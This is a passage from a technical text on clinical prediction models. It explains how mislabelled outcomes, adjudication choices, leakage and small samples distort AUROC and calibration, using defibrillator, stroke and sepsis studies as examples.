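Expert review is the usual reference for such comparisons, but experts also make mistakes. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, combined seven trials with 46,691 patients. In each trial, the trial's doctors at each hospital reported events, and a central committee that did not know the patients' treatment decided whether those events met the trial's definition. The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported deaths from cardiovascular causes, but only 62% to 88% of reported hospital stays for heart failure.

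Patients whose events the committees rejected generally did no better afterwards than those whose events were confirmed. In PARADIGM-HF, a trial of 8,442 people with weak hearts, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed hospital stay for heart failure and 36.4% after a rejected one. Many of the rejected events were probably real. In PARAGON-HF, another of the trials, nearly 92% of rejections were due to missing documents on the patient's symptoms, signs or treatment. It may also be that any hospital stay is a bad sign in people this ill.

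A committee that requires full documentation will rarely confirm an event that didn't happen, but it will miss events at hospitals that keep poor notes. That may be acceptable in a trial. In training data, however, it means that uncertain cases are labelled as non-events, and the model learns to predict low risk for patients at those hospitals. A third category, for events that the evidence can neither confirm nor rule out, would keep these patients from being counted as event-free.

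Committees can also change a result. For *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) used freedom-of-information law to obtain the event file of a large trial comparing the anti-clotting drugs ticagrelor and clopidogrel. The committee and the local doctors disagreed on 211 of 1,878 main outcome events (11%). The committee's decision favoured ticagrelor in 139 of these cases and clopidogrel in 72. Serebruany and colleagues are critics of the trial and suspect bias. The counts do not show who was right about any patient, but they show why reviewers should not know anything that could sway them, including the predicted risk when the labels are for a classifier.

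### How random label errors lower the AUROC

If label errors are unrelated to the model's predictions, the strokes missing from claims have the same distribution of predicted risks as the strokes that claims captured, and patients wrongly labelled as having a stroke have the same distribution as other patients without one. The effect on the AUROC can then be calculated by counting pairs of patients.

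PPV is the probability that a patient labelled "stroke" had a stroke, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that a patient labelled "no stroke" did not. Here, both describe the accuracy of the label, not of the model. For ischaemic stroke in claims data, PPV is 607 ÷ 1,201, or 0.505, and NPV is 0.994.

| Truth about the pair | How often | In the stroke data | Chance that the model ranks the patient labelled "stroke" higher |
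|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | PPV × NPV | 50.3% | True AUROC |
| Neither patient had a stroke | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 49.2% | 0.5 |
| Both patients had a stroke | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Both labels are wrong | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | 0.3% | 1 − true AUROC |

Multiplying each chance by how often it applies and adding the results gives:

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

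*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves an equivalent formula for any two groups of patients whose labels are partly wrong.

In the stroke data, PPV + NPV − 1 is almost exactly 0.5, so label errors halve the amount by which a model's AUROC exceeds 0.5. A perfect model would score about 0.75, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to score 0.65. AUROC compares pairs of patients, one labelled as having had a stroke and one not. In nearly half of these pairs, neither patient had a stroke, so no model can rank them better than chance. The highest possible AUROC would be 0.69 for gastrointestinal bleeding, 0.54 for other major bleeding, and 0.76 for major bleeding in the British records. These limits are approximate and probably too low, because the registry and the trial missed some real events and because Faridi and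 colleagues counted events rather than patients.

When events are rare, the measured AUROC is lowered mainly by labels that record events that didn't happen. Missed events lower it only slightly. Suppose 12% of patients truly have an event, and the label misses half of these events at random but never adds a false one. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.78. The effect on calibration would be much larger, since a model that predicted every risk correctly would have an O:E ratio of 0.5. If the developers recalibrated the model to fit these labels, it would predict half of each patient's true risk.

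Label errors also make measured sensitivity and specificity depend on how common the event is, as *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* shows. Suppose the earlier model, with sensitivity and specificity both 75%, is tested against a label that captures 95% of events and wrongly marks 2% of patients without an event as having one. The model's sensitivity would appear to be 68% at the hospital where 12% of recipients need therapy and 58% at the hospital where 4% do. Someone comparing these results might conclude that the model had failed to transfer, even though the model and the quality of the label are the same at both hospitals.

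Random label errors do less harm in training than one would expect from these figures. Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. Charoenphakdee and colleagues studied symmetric losses, in which the penalties a prediction would get under a "yes" label and under a "no" label always add up to the same amount. With such a loss and enough data, the ranking that looks best on the faulty labels is also the best on the true ones. But they also prove that symmetric losses cannot recover each patient's probability of the event, so a model trained this way is useful only for ranking.

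### How other label errors raise the AUROC

The formula gives the wrong answer when label errors are related to the predictors, and these errors can make a model look better than it is. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the chance that a patient is labelled as having had the event when the error rates differ from patient to patient. In medical terms:

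labelled risk = (label's sensitivity × true risk) + (label's false-positive rate × (1 − true risk))

Suppose a clinic has 2,000 defibrillator recipients, each with a 10% risk of arrhythmia. It gives the 1,000 with worse kidney function a home monitor that sends the device's recordings every night. The other 1,000 have their devices read only at clinic visits, by which time some recordings are gone. If the label captures 90% of arrhythmias in the first group and 45% in the second, with no false positives, the risks calculated from the labels are 9% and 4.5%.

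A model that predicts arrhythmia from kidney function alone would then have an observed AUROC of 0.59. Its true AUROC is 0.50, because kidney function does not affect the risk of arrhythmia in this example. The difference arises because the clinic watches some patients more closely than others. If the true risks were instead 12% and 8%, the true AUROC would be 0.56 and the observed one 0.63. Testing the model elsewhere would not expose the problem if other hospitals also watch their sicker patients more closely. An analyst who assumed random errors and applied the correction formula would raise an AUROC that was already too high.

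Menon and colleagues prove that some uneven errors leave the ranking intact. This holds, for example, when labels are least reliable for the patients whose outcome is hardest to determine, as might happen when experts read ambiguous tracings. The proof does not cover errors that depend on something else, such as how closely a clinic watches the patient.

Label errors distort predicted probabilities more than they distort the ranking of patients by risk. If 2% of patients with the outcome and 2% of those without it are mislabelled, a patient whose true risk is 5% has a 6.8% chance of being labelled as having the outcome. A doctor who wants to act at a true risk of 5% would need to set the classifier's threshold at 6.8%, and would have to know the error rates to work that out.

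### How a defibrillator's recordings become a label

Outcome labels taken from defibrillator logs need checking. The device records the rhythms it treats, but each record passes through several steps before it becomes a "yes" in a training table, and errors can enter at each step.

Whether an ICD delivers therapy depends on its detection settings, which doctors may choose to suit the patient. A patient whose doctor worries about slow tachycardias and sets the device to treat them will receive more therapy than a patient with the same rhythms and a less worried doctor. Drugs have a similar effect. *Temporal evolution of clinical event risk after primary-prevention ICD implantation* (Guzmán, Diaz Uberti and colleagues, 2026) allowed for amiodarone partly because the drug changes how readily the device delivers therapy. The resulting errors in the outcome labels are related to the predictors,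 so they can raise a model's apparent AUROC.

When a device delivers therapy, it stores an electrogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity recorded through its own wires. The device also classifies the rhythm, but not always correctly. Guzmán and colleagues therefore had two heart-rhythm specialists independently review the electrograms for every therapy delivered to 194 patients at two hospitals in Buenos Aires. A therapy counted as appropriate only if both specialists thought so, and 70 patients had at least one appropriate therapy. This rule keeps out false alarms, but it also counts a therapy as not appropriate whenever the specialists disagree. Teams that use it should report how often that happened.

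Some therapies have no electrogram to review. A device's memory is limited, so new episodes can overwrite old ones, and recordings can also be lost when a patient changes clinics or the generator is replaced. Researchers must then accept the device's own classification, count the therapy as inappropriate or treat the label as missing. Suppose 100 patients in a study had therapy and 15 have no usable recording. If reviewers judge that 70 of the other 85 had appropriate therapy, the true number among all 100 is between 70 and 85. Patients with many episodes are the most likely to have had recordings overwritten, so the missing recordings may be concentrated among those at highest risk.

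Some ventricular tachycardias stop by themselves. Once a device has ended one with pacing, nobody can know, even from the electrogram, whether it would have stopped ten seconds later. Even a perfectly reviewed label of "appropriate therapy" therefore does not mean that the patient would otherwise have died.

Adding deaths from any cause to the label creates a different problem, because a model trained on the combined outcome would partly predict who dies of causes that a defibrillator does not prevent. Guzmán and colleagues compared defibrillator recipients whose hearts had been damaged by Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, with other recipients. The rate of their main outcome (appropriate therapy or death from any cause, whichever came first) was 42% lower in the Chagas group. For appropriate therapy alone, with death treated as a competing risk, the estimated reduction was only 16%,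 and the data were also consistent with no difference or a higher rate.

### Device therapy as a substitute for sudden death

Doctors implant defibrillators to prevent sudden cardiac death. Because the devices prevent many of these deaths, a study of recipients can't observe the outcome directly, so researchers use appropriate therapy from the device as a substitute. *Sudden cardiac death after myocardial infarction* (Peek, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) pooled 20 datasets on heart attack survivors and others with weak hearts due to coronary disease. Its results show how much the two outcomes can differ among patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less.

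| | With a defibrillator | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,543 | 25,058 |
| Outcome | First appropriate therapy | Sudden cardiac death or cardiac arrest |
| Risk at 12 months | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Risk at 36 months | 18.4% | 3.4% |

By 36 months, appropriate therapy was more than five times as common as sudden death. It is tempting to conclude that only about one therapy in five prevented a death, but this would be right only if the two groups had the same underlying risk. Peek and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gap:

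- Many of the arrhythmias that defibrillators treated would not have been fatal.
- Doctors had selected the recipients, who may have been at higher risk of arrhythmia than those who went without.
- The settings of the devices, which the analysis did not control for, affect how often they deliver therapy.

The groups clearly differed. Device recipients were on average 64 years old and 85% were men, while patients without a device were on average 73 and 68% were men. Follow-up started at implantation for recipients and, for the others, 40 days after the heart attack or at enrolment, whichever came later. A smaller part of the study, limited to patients who had had magnetic resonance imaging of the heart, suggests how much the choice of patients matters. In this group, 17.4% of recipients had appropriate therapy by 36 months, close to the figure in the main analysis, but 7.3% of patients without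 a device died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, more than twice the percentage in the main analysis. The ratio of the first rate to the second was therefore under two and a half, compared with over five in the main analysis.

No single conversion factor can therefore turn a predicted risk of therapy into a risk of sudden death. The team thought that counting only therapy for ventricular fibrillation would have been a better proxy for sudden death, but too few of the data sets recorded which rhythm had triggered the device. Their models predicted neither outcome well.

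If the 4% given for the 69-year-old patient with the nearly flat battery refers to appropriate therapy, his risk of dying suddenly without a new generator is probably lower, but nobody can work out from it how much lower. A model that predicts therapy could also mislead a doctor about who needs a device most, because a predictor of harmless tachycardias would help it predict therapy but not sudden death.

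### What autopsies find after sudden deaths

Sudden death is an uncertain label because, without an autopsy, doctors usually infer the cause from how quickly the person died and what witnesses saw. A blocked artery, a torn heart muscle, a stroke or an overdose can look the same, and a defibrillator cannot treat any of them.

POST SCD, a San Francisco study, used autopsies to check presumed sudden cardiac deaths. According to *Heritable Burden of Community Sudden Death by Autopsy and Molecular Phenotyping*, a pathologist examined the heart and brain in detail and tested fluid from the eye, and most of the dead were also screened for drugs. A committee then combined the findings with the person's medical records and classified a death as arrhythmic if it found no other cause, such as an overdose or a failing heart muscle. *Countywide burden, pathology, and genetics of lethal hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*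 reports that only 558 of 1,022 presumed sudden cardiac deaths (55%) were arrhythmic.

If "presumed sudden cardiac death" is the label and arrhythmic death is the true event, the label's PPV is therefore about 0.55. Even if the label missed no arrhythmic deaths, a perfect model of arrhythmic death would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 when scored against it, assuming the errors were random. The VALIANT trial gave a similar figure for heart attack survivors, who may differ from the general population of San Francisco. *Risk Stratification of Sudden Cardiac Death After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a review, reports that autopsies in the trial attributed 51% of 105 sudden deaths to a presumed arrhythmia, 27% to another heart attack and 12% to a rupture of the heart. In the first month after the original heart attack, only 20% were arrhythmic, so the label's PPV depends on when follow-up begins.

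Expert committees can also miss the cause of death when they have no autopsy. In OPTIMAAL, another trial in heart attack patients, pathologists found a new heart attack in 102 of 180 people who had an autopsy, but the trial's committee, working from clinical data, had diagnosed a new heart attack in only 29, according to *High N-Terminal proB-Type Natriuretic Peptide Indicates Elevated Risk of Death*. Only 19% of those who died had an autopsy, and doctors may have requested it for the more puzzling deaths, so the committee may have done better on the rest. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* treats a heart attack as only a possible cause when someone dies suddenly without an electrocardiogram or an autopsy.

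Autopsy is also imperfect, because an arrhythmia leaves no trace in a dead heart. Pathologists diagnose it by ruling out other causes, so some deaths they call arrhythmic may have had a cause they did not find. Counting device therapies overstates the number of deaths that a defibrillator would prevent, because some therapies treat harmless arrhythmias. Presumed sudden deaths include some that no defibrillator could have prevented. A study is more informative if it reports both outcomes rather than only one.

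### One sepsis model and three definitions

Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as the event. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several official definitions, and no single test establishes who has it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Early Detection of Sepsis Model, sold by the health-record company Epic, against three of these definitions. The team had trained the model on their own patients using the Sepsis-3 definition. It produced a score every 15 minutes during 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024, and clinicians did not see the scores.

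| Definition | Main purpose | What sets the time of onset | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | A culture or antibiotics | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

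The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, with the same model and the same patients. Had two separate studies reported those figures, readers would probably have concluded that one model was much better than the other. The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, a definition the model was not trained on. The area under the precision-recall curve was largest for Sepsis-3, but Sepsis-3 also had the most cases, which raises that measure. Relative to chance, the model did best on SEP-1 by that measure too.

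The definitions also identify different patients. Of 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission, 374 counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, 44 under SEP-1 and 6 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. A hospital needs a different label for early warning in its emergency department than for predicting its official quality scores.

Two of the definitions require an order for a culture or antibiotics, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. A model could therefore score well by detecting that suspicion, for example from other tests they have just ordered. To check for this, Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis using only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1 and not at all for the other definitions. An earlier study of version 1 by another team had found a drop from 0.62 to 0.47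 in a similar test.

The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. This is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly. Some of the fall may reflect a change in the patients being compared, because the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, as it tends to do when the event is more common. But part of the model's overall AUROC may also come from patients whom doctors were already worried about.

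Clinicians did not see the model's scores, so the scores could not influence the labels. If clinicians had seen a high score, some would have ordered cultures and antibiotics because of it, and some of those patients would then have met the outcome definition. A model in daily use can therefore help produce the labels that seem to confirm its predictions.

### Automated adjudication

Expert review is slow and expensive. Wandel and colleagues cite an estimate of more than £2,000 for every event that central review corrects. A registry with tens of thousands of patients cannot afford expert review for every patient, so it needs a way to automate the work.

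The simplest way to assign outcome labels is to use fixed rules. The algorithm used by the registry of appendage occluders agreed with an expert committee on more than 90% of a sample of major adverse events. It works on forms that staff fill in from the medical record, so it depends on people noticing and describing the event. The British bleeding rules used codes alone, with no one reading the notes, and agreed much less well with expert review.

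Large language models might close part of this gap. Dutta and colleagues point out that these models can pick up details from clinical notes that codes and test results leave out, such as a doctor's suspicion of infection. They discuss using such details as predictors, but a language model could also use them to produce labels. Anyone who uses a model this way should test it as Faridi and colleagues tested claims, by measuring sensitivity and PPV separately for each type of event. Overall agreement is not enough, because it can exceed 98% for a rare event even when half the positive labels are wrong.

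A language model cannot recover evidence that nobody recorded, and most of the rejected events in PARAGON-HF lacked documents. The model may also fill such gaps with plausible guesses, so it needs the option of answering "cannot tell". Errors can also go unnoticed if the same notes supply both the predictors and the label. Suppose a doctor writes "probable ventricular tachycardia" after a patient faints, but the rhythm was atrial fibrillation. If a classifier reads an early note and a language model labels the patient from a later copy of it, both will repeat the doctor's mistake, and the classifier's prediction will count as correct. Checking a sample of labels against electrograms or other evidence outside the notes would reveal such errors.

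### What a label audit should contain

A label audit is a planned check of a sample of labels against better evidence, done before anyone relies on a model's results. It should begin with an exact definition of the event, including the codes or device therapies that count, the period covered and the device settings in use. If experts use more than one definition, auditors should score the model on each.

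The sample needs patients labelled "no" as well as patients labelled "yes", because reviewing only the positives gives the PPV but cannot reveal missed events. Positives are fairly easy to check, because reviewing 200 of them when half are right gives a PPV accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Missed events are harder to find. In the Medicare data, only about 1 in 180 entries without a stroke in claims had one in the registry, so a random sample of 500 such entries would include about three missed strokes. It is more efficient to review extra patients from groups where missed events are likely, such as those who went to hospital around the right time with a different diagnosis, and then weight the results to represent all patients.

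A small check can make labels seem more reliable than they are. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their computer queries and sepsis definitions by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. Even if all 35 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. If the records were drawn from all visits, with or without sepsis, only about one would have been a sepsis case.

At least two reviewers should judge each case without seeing the model's prediction or each other's decision. The audit should report how often they disagreed, who settled the disagreements, and how many cases had too little evidence to judge. Counting all of these cases first as events and then as non-events shows how much they could change the results.

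The audit should then break down the label's error rates by predicted risk, hospital, device settings and how closely each patient was monitored. Only this breakdown can distinguish random errors, which usually make a model look worse, from errors that make it look better. If the label captures 90% of events among patients with high predicted risk but only 45% among those with low predicted risk, the model's measured AUROC is too high, even if overall agreement is good.

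The team should recalculate the model's AUROC and calibration on the audited patients, using the corrected labels and the same weights. For a defibrillator model, the audit should list which rhythm triggered each appropriate therapy and how long that rhythm lasted, so that a doctor can see how many of the predicted events were ventricular fibrillation and how many were tachycardias that might have stopped without treatment.

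## Studies that build and test a model on the same records

Even with sound labels, a developer has to show that a model works on patients it was not trained on. Many teams have records from only one hospital group, so they train and test on the same collection. Such testing can reveal overfitting, but not faults that affect the whole collection. The 2026 Berlin study of defibrillator recipients shows how such faults can arise even in careful work.

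### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Because of overfitting, a model nearly always performs better on the patients it was trained on than it would on new ones. The simplest remedy is to set aside some patients, often a fifth, for testing. In a small study, this removes data needed for training, and the result depends heavily on which patients are in the test group.

Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing. The analyst divides the patients into, say, five groups, trains a model on four and predicts the outcomes of the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been left out once. Each patient's prediction therefore comes from a model trained without that patient's record.

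Cross-validation can still overestimate the model's performance if the analyst also uses it to choose the model's settings. If the analyst tries 50 settings and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. Nested cross-validation prevents this by choosing the settings through an inner round of cross-validation within the four training groups and using the fifth group only for testing.

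Bootstrap correction estimates how much testing a model on its training records inflates its score, then subtracts that amount. From 500 patients, the analyst draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and rebuilds the model on this sample. Suppose the models rebuilt on several hundred such samples have an average AUROC of 0.88 on their own samples but 0.80 on the original patients. The difference of 0.08 is called optimism. If the original model had an AUROC of 0.85 on its training patients, the corrected figure is 0.77. The analyst has to repeat every model-building step for each sample, including the selection of predictors, or the correction will be too small.

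All these methods estimate how well the model would do on new patients from the same source, with records made in the same way. If reviewers mistook some atrial fibrillation for ventricular tachycardia, the test groups contain the same mistake, and a model that reproduces it scores well. A predictor that contains information from after time zero also contains it in the test groups. If a registry leaves out patients whom doctors turned down for a defibrillator, those patients are missing from every test group, however the records are divided.

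### The Berlin defibrillator study

Chiba and colleagues developed their model on 514 people who received a defibrillator at two Berlin sites between 2020 and 2025. Follow-up averaged 404 days, and 77 patients (15%) had appropriate therapy. The team compared logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, with three methods that combine many decision trees. The best of these was gradient boosting, which builds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

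The team used nested cross-validation with five outer groups and three inner ones. Each outer test group had only about 15 patients with an event, and each inner training set had about 41. The team filled in missing values separately within each round, so test patients could not influence the training data. But they chose the best of the four methods by its score on the outer test groups, so that score is probably slightly too high.

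The researchers built the model with and without one predictor, non-sustained ventricular tachycardia (NSVT), which is a short run of fast ventricular beats that stops by itself.

| Prediction | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Same 15% risk for everyone | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| Logistic regression without NSVT | 0.51 | 0.193 |
| Gradient boosting without NSVT | 0.62 | 0.133 |
| Logistic regression with NSVT | 0.78 | 0.14 |
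| Gradient boosting with NSVT | 0.81 | 0.106 |
| NSVT alone | 0.79 | 0.098 |

The first and last rows are calculated from the study's patient counts. NSVT had occurred in 58 of the 77 patients who had therapy and in 74 of the 437 who did not. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity (here 75%) and specificity (83%), or 0.79. A doctor who assigned a risk of 44% to everyone with NSVT and 5% to everyone else would get a better Brier score than the full model. Those two percentages come from the same patients used to compute the score, but estimating only two numbers allows little overfitting.

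Chiba and colleagues also conclude that NSVT accounts for most of the model's performance. Without it, the boosted model's probabilities were slightly worse than the average risk applied to every patient. How far readers can trust the study's result therefore depends mostly on how the team recorded NSVT.

### Predictors timed backwards from the event

For patients who received therapy, the Berlin team used the latest readings before it and ignored non-sustained ventricular tachycardia (NSVT) in the preceding 30 days. For patients who did not, the team used the latest readings before the end of follow-up. The team describes this approach as dynamic risk assessment that avoids unintended leakage.

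The 30-day gap excludes runs of nonsustained ventricular tachycardia (NSVT) that occur shortly before a therapy, when a warning might come too late to use. But the cut-off date still depends on a therapy that no doctor could foresee, and the gap applies only to NSVT, not to the heart tracings.

Differences in length of follow-up also affect the apparent link between NSVT and therapy. A patient who received a device a month before data collection ended had little time to have either. Such patients tend to have "no" in both columns, which strengthens the apparent link. But a first therapy ends the period in which NSVT can count, and this weakens it. The study does not show which effect is larger.

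Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, showed how badly a model can fail when researchers choose its training data by counting back from the event. They took US insurance claims for 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 who did not. They trained models on one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women. The models did well on test data selected in the same way. They did far worse when the team used January claims to predict who would give birth that year, largely because they gave very low probabilities to women who gave birth in the autumn and whose January claims held few signs of pregnancy. A neural network did better than logistic regression on the first test but worse on the more realistic January test.

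Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that childbirth is an extreme example, because pregnancy changes a woman's records so abruptly. The Berlin team's check suggests a smaller effect. When they limited all predictors to the first 90 days after implantation, AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.68. The Brier score was 0.124, only slightly better than the 0.127 obtained by assigning everyone the average risk.

Leakage does not explain all of that fall, because older information usually predicts less well and fewer patients have had NSVT by day 90. The figure of 0.68 may also have timing problems. The reported sensitivity of 75.3% corresponds to 58 of 77 patients, so the analysis seems to have kept all 77 events, including any before day 90.

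A landmark analysis would avoid this. The analyst chooses a date that a doctor can also identify, such as the clinic visit three months after implantation, and includes only patients who have had no therapy by then. The predictors use only earlier information, and the label covers a fixed period afterwards, such as the next year. Repeating this for later visits gives a model that updates risk over time. Chiba and colleagues recommend this design for future studies and accept that they cannot rule out bias from the timing of their predictors, particularly NSVT.

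### When one device records both predictor and label

NSVT and appropriate therapy often come from the same device log, and the device's settings affect which one is recorded. Suppose a patient has a run of 35 beats at 180 per minute that would have stopped by itself. A device set to treat that rate after 30 beats delivers pacing, so the label is "yes". A device set to treat it after 40 beats records NSVT, so the predictor is "yes" and the label is "no". A device set to ignore anything below 200 beats per minute may record neither.

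Doctors in Berlin chose the device settings for each patient. On average, the devices counted a rhythm as tachycardia from about 175 beats per minute in patients who had therapy and from about 182 in the others. A device with a lower limit detects more rhythms, both those it treats and those that stop before treatment. NSVT and therapy can therefore appear together in the data partly because of how doctors programmed the devices. Doctors may also have set lower limits for patients already known to have slow tachycardias, in which case the setting does reflect risk.

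Including the settings as predictors lets a model allow for some of this, but the team used the settings from the time of implantation, which doctors could change later. A separate recording from a wearable monitor, read by the same rules for every patient, would be a cleaner source of NSVT data.

The label also has an odd pattern. All 18 patients with inappropriate therapy also had appropriate therapy, and none of the 437 others had any. This is very unlikely to be chance, since most recipients were among those 437. The team may have looked for inappropriate therapy mainly in patients already known to have had appropriate therapy, or reviewers may have misclassified some episodes. Cross-validation could not detect either problem.

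### Missing measurements that give away the outcome

In the Berlin data, the RR interval (the time between two heartbeats on a heart tracing) was missing for 48% of patients without therapy and 22% of those with it. The device's detection limit was missing for 27% and 6%, respectively. Patients who have just had a shock are likely to get a heart tracing and a thorough device check, and researchers may search harder for the records of patients who had an event. The RR interval can be calculated from the heart rate, which was missing half as often, so many of the gaps must reflect how people compiled the data rather than which tests patients had.

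These gaps are associated with the outcome. Of the 289 patients with a recorded RR interval, 21% had therapy, compared with 8% of the 225 without one. Predicting therapy solely from whether an RR interval was recorded gives an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.62 for the boosted model without NSVT.

Chiba and colleagues gave their models no column showing which values were missing, because they did not want the models to learn the habits of particular centres. But they replaced each missing number with the median, which gives all patients with a gap the same value. A method based on decision trees can separate that value from those just above and below it, and so partly recover which patients had gaps. The published results don't show whether this happened. The team repeated the main analysis without variables missing in more than 40% of patients, and the AUROC was still 0.80. But that analysis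 still included NSVT, so it provides little evidence about the weaker model, and it also kept the detection limit.

If a hospital used such a model, staff would enter the RR interval at every visit, before anyone knew the outcome, so a missing value would no longer help predict it. Developers can check for this problem by training a second model only on which values are missing. If that model predicts the outcome, they should find out why before trusting the main one.

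### Models from Zagreb and Pittsburgh

The Zagreb team published two analyses of the same 607 defibrillator recipients. *Improving Risk Stratification in Sudden Cardiac Death Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (Ivandic, Pervan and colleagues, 2025) used logistic regression and reported an AUROC of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.83). In the later paper, Ivandic and colleagues tried several machine-learning methods, the best of which reached 0.76. Both papers used a random fifth of the patients for testing. The reported percentages imply 122 test patients, 37 of whom had appropriate therapy, so the 0.02 difference in AUROC means very little. The later paper also reports 16 sets of results on these patients, so its best AUROC is partly luck.

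Its highlighted model found 36 of the 37 patients who had therapy, a sensitivity of 97%, but it flagged 95 of the 122 patients in total. The team had chosen the F2 score, which weights sensitivity much more heavily than positive predictive value. The model's F2 was 0.74, compared with 0.69 for flagging every patient.

Length of follow-up was one of the most influential predictors in both papers, although a doctor cannot know it in advance. Patients observed for longer had more time to receive therapy, so the models gave them higher risks. This improved the models' scores in both cross-validation and the test set, because follow-up length was available for every patient in the collection.

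In *Developing and evaluating machine learning models*, Gohel, Daidone and colleagues (2026) report a much higher AUROC of 0.92 for gradient boosting with 176 predictors, measured on patients set aside for testing. They used records from 5,286 people treated for cardiac arrest in the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system, of whom 202 were later admitted with a second arrest.

Much of this also comes from one predictor. A discharge code for ventricular tachycardia at the first admission was present in 166 of the 202 patients with a recurrence and 646 of the other 5,084, and that code alone gives an AUROC of about 0.85. The same code also helps define the outcome, since a later admission coded as ventricular tachycardia counts as a second cardiac arrest. The model may therefore partly predict readmission for ventricular tachycardia without cardiac arrest.

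Time zero is also a problem in this study. The predictors include discharge codes and whether the patient received a defibrillator during the first stay, so the model can only be used at discharge. The paper does not list death before discharge among its exclusions. If patients who died in hospital stayed in the data, they count as having no recurrence, and a model could score well by predicting who was likely to leave hospital alive. A defibrillator implanted during the stay would be a strong sign of survival to discharge.

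### Machine learning against regression

Machine-learning methods can find curved relationships and combinations of predictors that nobody specified in advance. Whether this helps depends on how many such patterns the data contain and whether there are enough patients to learn them from.

One study compared machine-learning models with logistic regression on 755,402 heart attack admissions from a US national registry between 2011 and 2016. The best machine-learning model had a C-index of 0.90 for death in hospital, and logistic regression had 0.89. But gradient boosting moved 27% of the patients whom regression had put at moderate or high risk into the low-risk group, and their death rates fitted that group better. Two models with nearly the same C-index can therefore give the same patient quite different risks.

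Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a 2019 review of 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, which found no advantage in AUROC for machine learning. Of the 71 studies in that review, 56 did not report calibration, so it could not settle which approach gives better probabilities. More recent work mostly points the same way:

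- *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models on about 63,000 older patients in British primary care. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients had the highest AUROC (0.733) and the lowest Brier score. Its calibration slope was still only 0.82, and before correction the models overestimated risk.
- *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* found almost identical discrimination and calibration for logistic regression and three tree-based methods.
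- *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, a meta-analysis of models for heart attack survivors, found that complex models did very well on training data but worse than logistic regression on validation data.

There are exceptions. In a Korean registry of 14,183 heart attack patients, *Machine learning enhances the performance of short and long-term mortality prediction model* found no advantage from machine learning for patients with the type of heart attack usually caused by a fully blocked artery. For the other main type, machine learning raised the AUROC for predicting death within a year from 0.81 to 0.86.

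In *Toward Better Risk Stratification for Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Recipients* (2022), a Chinese study of 887 patients, model performance depended much more on the outcome being predicted than on the method. For appropriate shocks, the best machine-learning model had a C-index of 0.62 and ordinary Cox regression 0.61. For death, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. The reported high significance of the difference for death is doubtful because there were only 222 test patients. The paper's confidence intervals extend only 0.008 either side of the estimates and appear to be for the average of 100 resamples. Intervals that reflected the number of patients would be about ten times as wide.

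The newest methods are tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on millions of simulated tables. A user supplies a table of past patients and gets a prediction for a new one without training anything. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three of them with a penalised logistic regression on simulated patients whose true risks were known. Two of the three came as close to the true risks as regression in nearly all of the 48 main scenarios, and were clearly better only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate. The third, TabICLv2, did worse than regression when events were rare and the sample was large. In 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the foundation models beat regression by more than a preset margin in 25% to 38% and lost by that much in none. They are a reasonable alternative to regression,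 but they still need data.

### How many patients a model needs

Chiba and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,697 patients and 255 events to develop their model. They had 514 and 77. The calculation follows a framework by the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues, and its main formula for yes-or-no outcomes is:

minimum patients = P ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)]

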